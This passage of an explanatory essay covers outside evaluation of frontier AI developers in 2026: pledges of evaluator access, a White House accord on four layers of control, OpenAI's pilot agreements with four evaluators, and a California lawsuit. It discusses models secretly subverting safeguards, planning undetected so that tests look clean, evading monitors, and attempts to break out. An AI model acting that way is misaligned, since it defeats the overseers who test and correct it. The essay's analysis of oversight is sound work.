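Most current outside checking of developers began in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Amodei wrote that evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

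The White House then got a broader but weaker commitment. On 29 September, Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
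2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The structure is sensible and resembles what banks have done for decades. But an auditor may check whether a company's controls work without asking whether such controls are enough for the system it is building.

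On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's account.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
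| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR had proposed, and the scope of a second study, on monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and it can't share results about internal-only models with the public |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

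Apollo's study comes closest to addressing the foundational problems. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan undetected, OpenAI would see clean tests and a clean record of internal use whether or not the model was trustworthy. The fourth claim deserves the most attention because AISI has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

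The study is also fairly large. If Apollo's six people work on it full-time, they will spend more than six times as many working days on it as the outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

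These terms are better than those in any of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Much will depend on how OpenAI uses "confidential", since almost anything about an unreleased model could qualify. But readers of a report with visible gaps will at least know that something is missing.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and called the four organisations good picks, but said the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

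Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired took the harsher view that the agreements are a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni said nobody had a good answer.

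The published terms support the dismissed employees' main point that this is not employee-level access, though people whom a company has just dismissed may judge it harshly. Their dismissal, whether or not it was justified, may also make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell the evaluators. Nathan Calvin, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, considers the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

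The limit on Transluce matters because OpenAI can launch a model for internal use only. Transluce could examine that model and find that OpenAI's alignment tests had missed something serious, but it couldn't tell the public.

None of these evaluators can block a launch. Anthropic's evaluators can publish their findings and OpenAI's can report theirs, while the accord gives the power to require changes to a committee of the company's own board. If Apollo found that OpenAI's models were evading their monitors, OpenAI would still decide what to do. These arrangements fall well short of the refusal rule, but they build the experience with frontier models that independent verifiers would need.

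Both companies have asked for laws that would go further. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, and limits on how far AI can build its own successors without people. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors (OpenAI's *AI policy window*). A company gives up very little by asking for a law, especially while the president opposes new rules, but it then becomes harder for that company to argue that such a law would be unworkable.

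### A review at every stage

For now, companies make these decisions internally, and OpenAI has described its process in the most detail. In September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before its release to customers. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's safety committee may oversee them, but OpenAI does not make clear whether they look at every model.

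The review before staff start using a model is the more important of the two, because the point of no return may come before public release.

OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once people use a model for real work, it needs more access, which also gives it more freedom to do damage. OpenAI then relies more on controls built into the product and on the model's alignment, the property it is least able to verify. It can usually correct the mistakes that result with today's models, but launching an AGI might itself mean making this shift.

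California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the four agreements were signed. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The court may reject these allegations, but it can order OpenAI to hand over documents that no evaluator has the right to see. If the state wins, OpenAI may have to change how it works.
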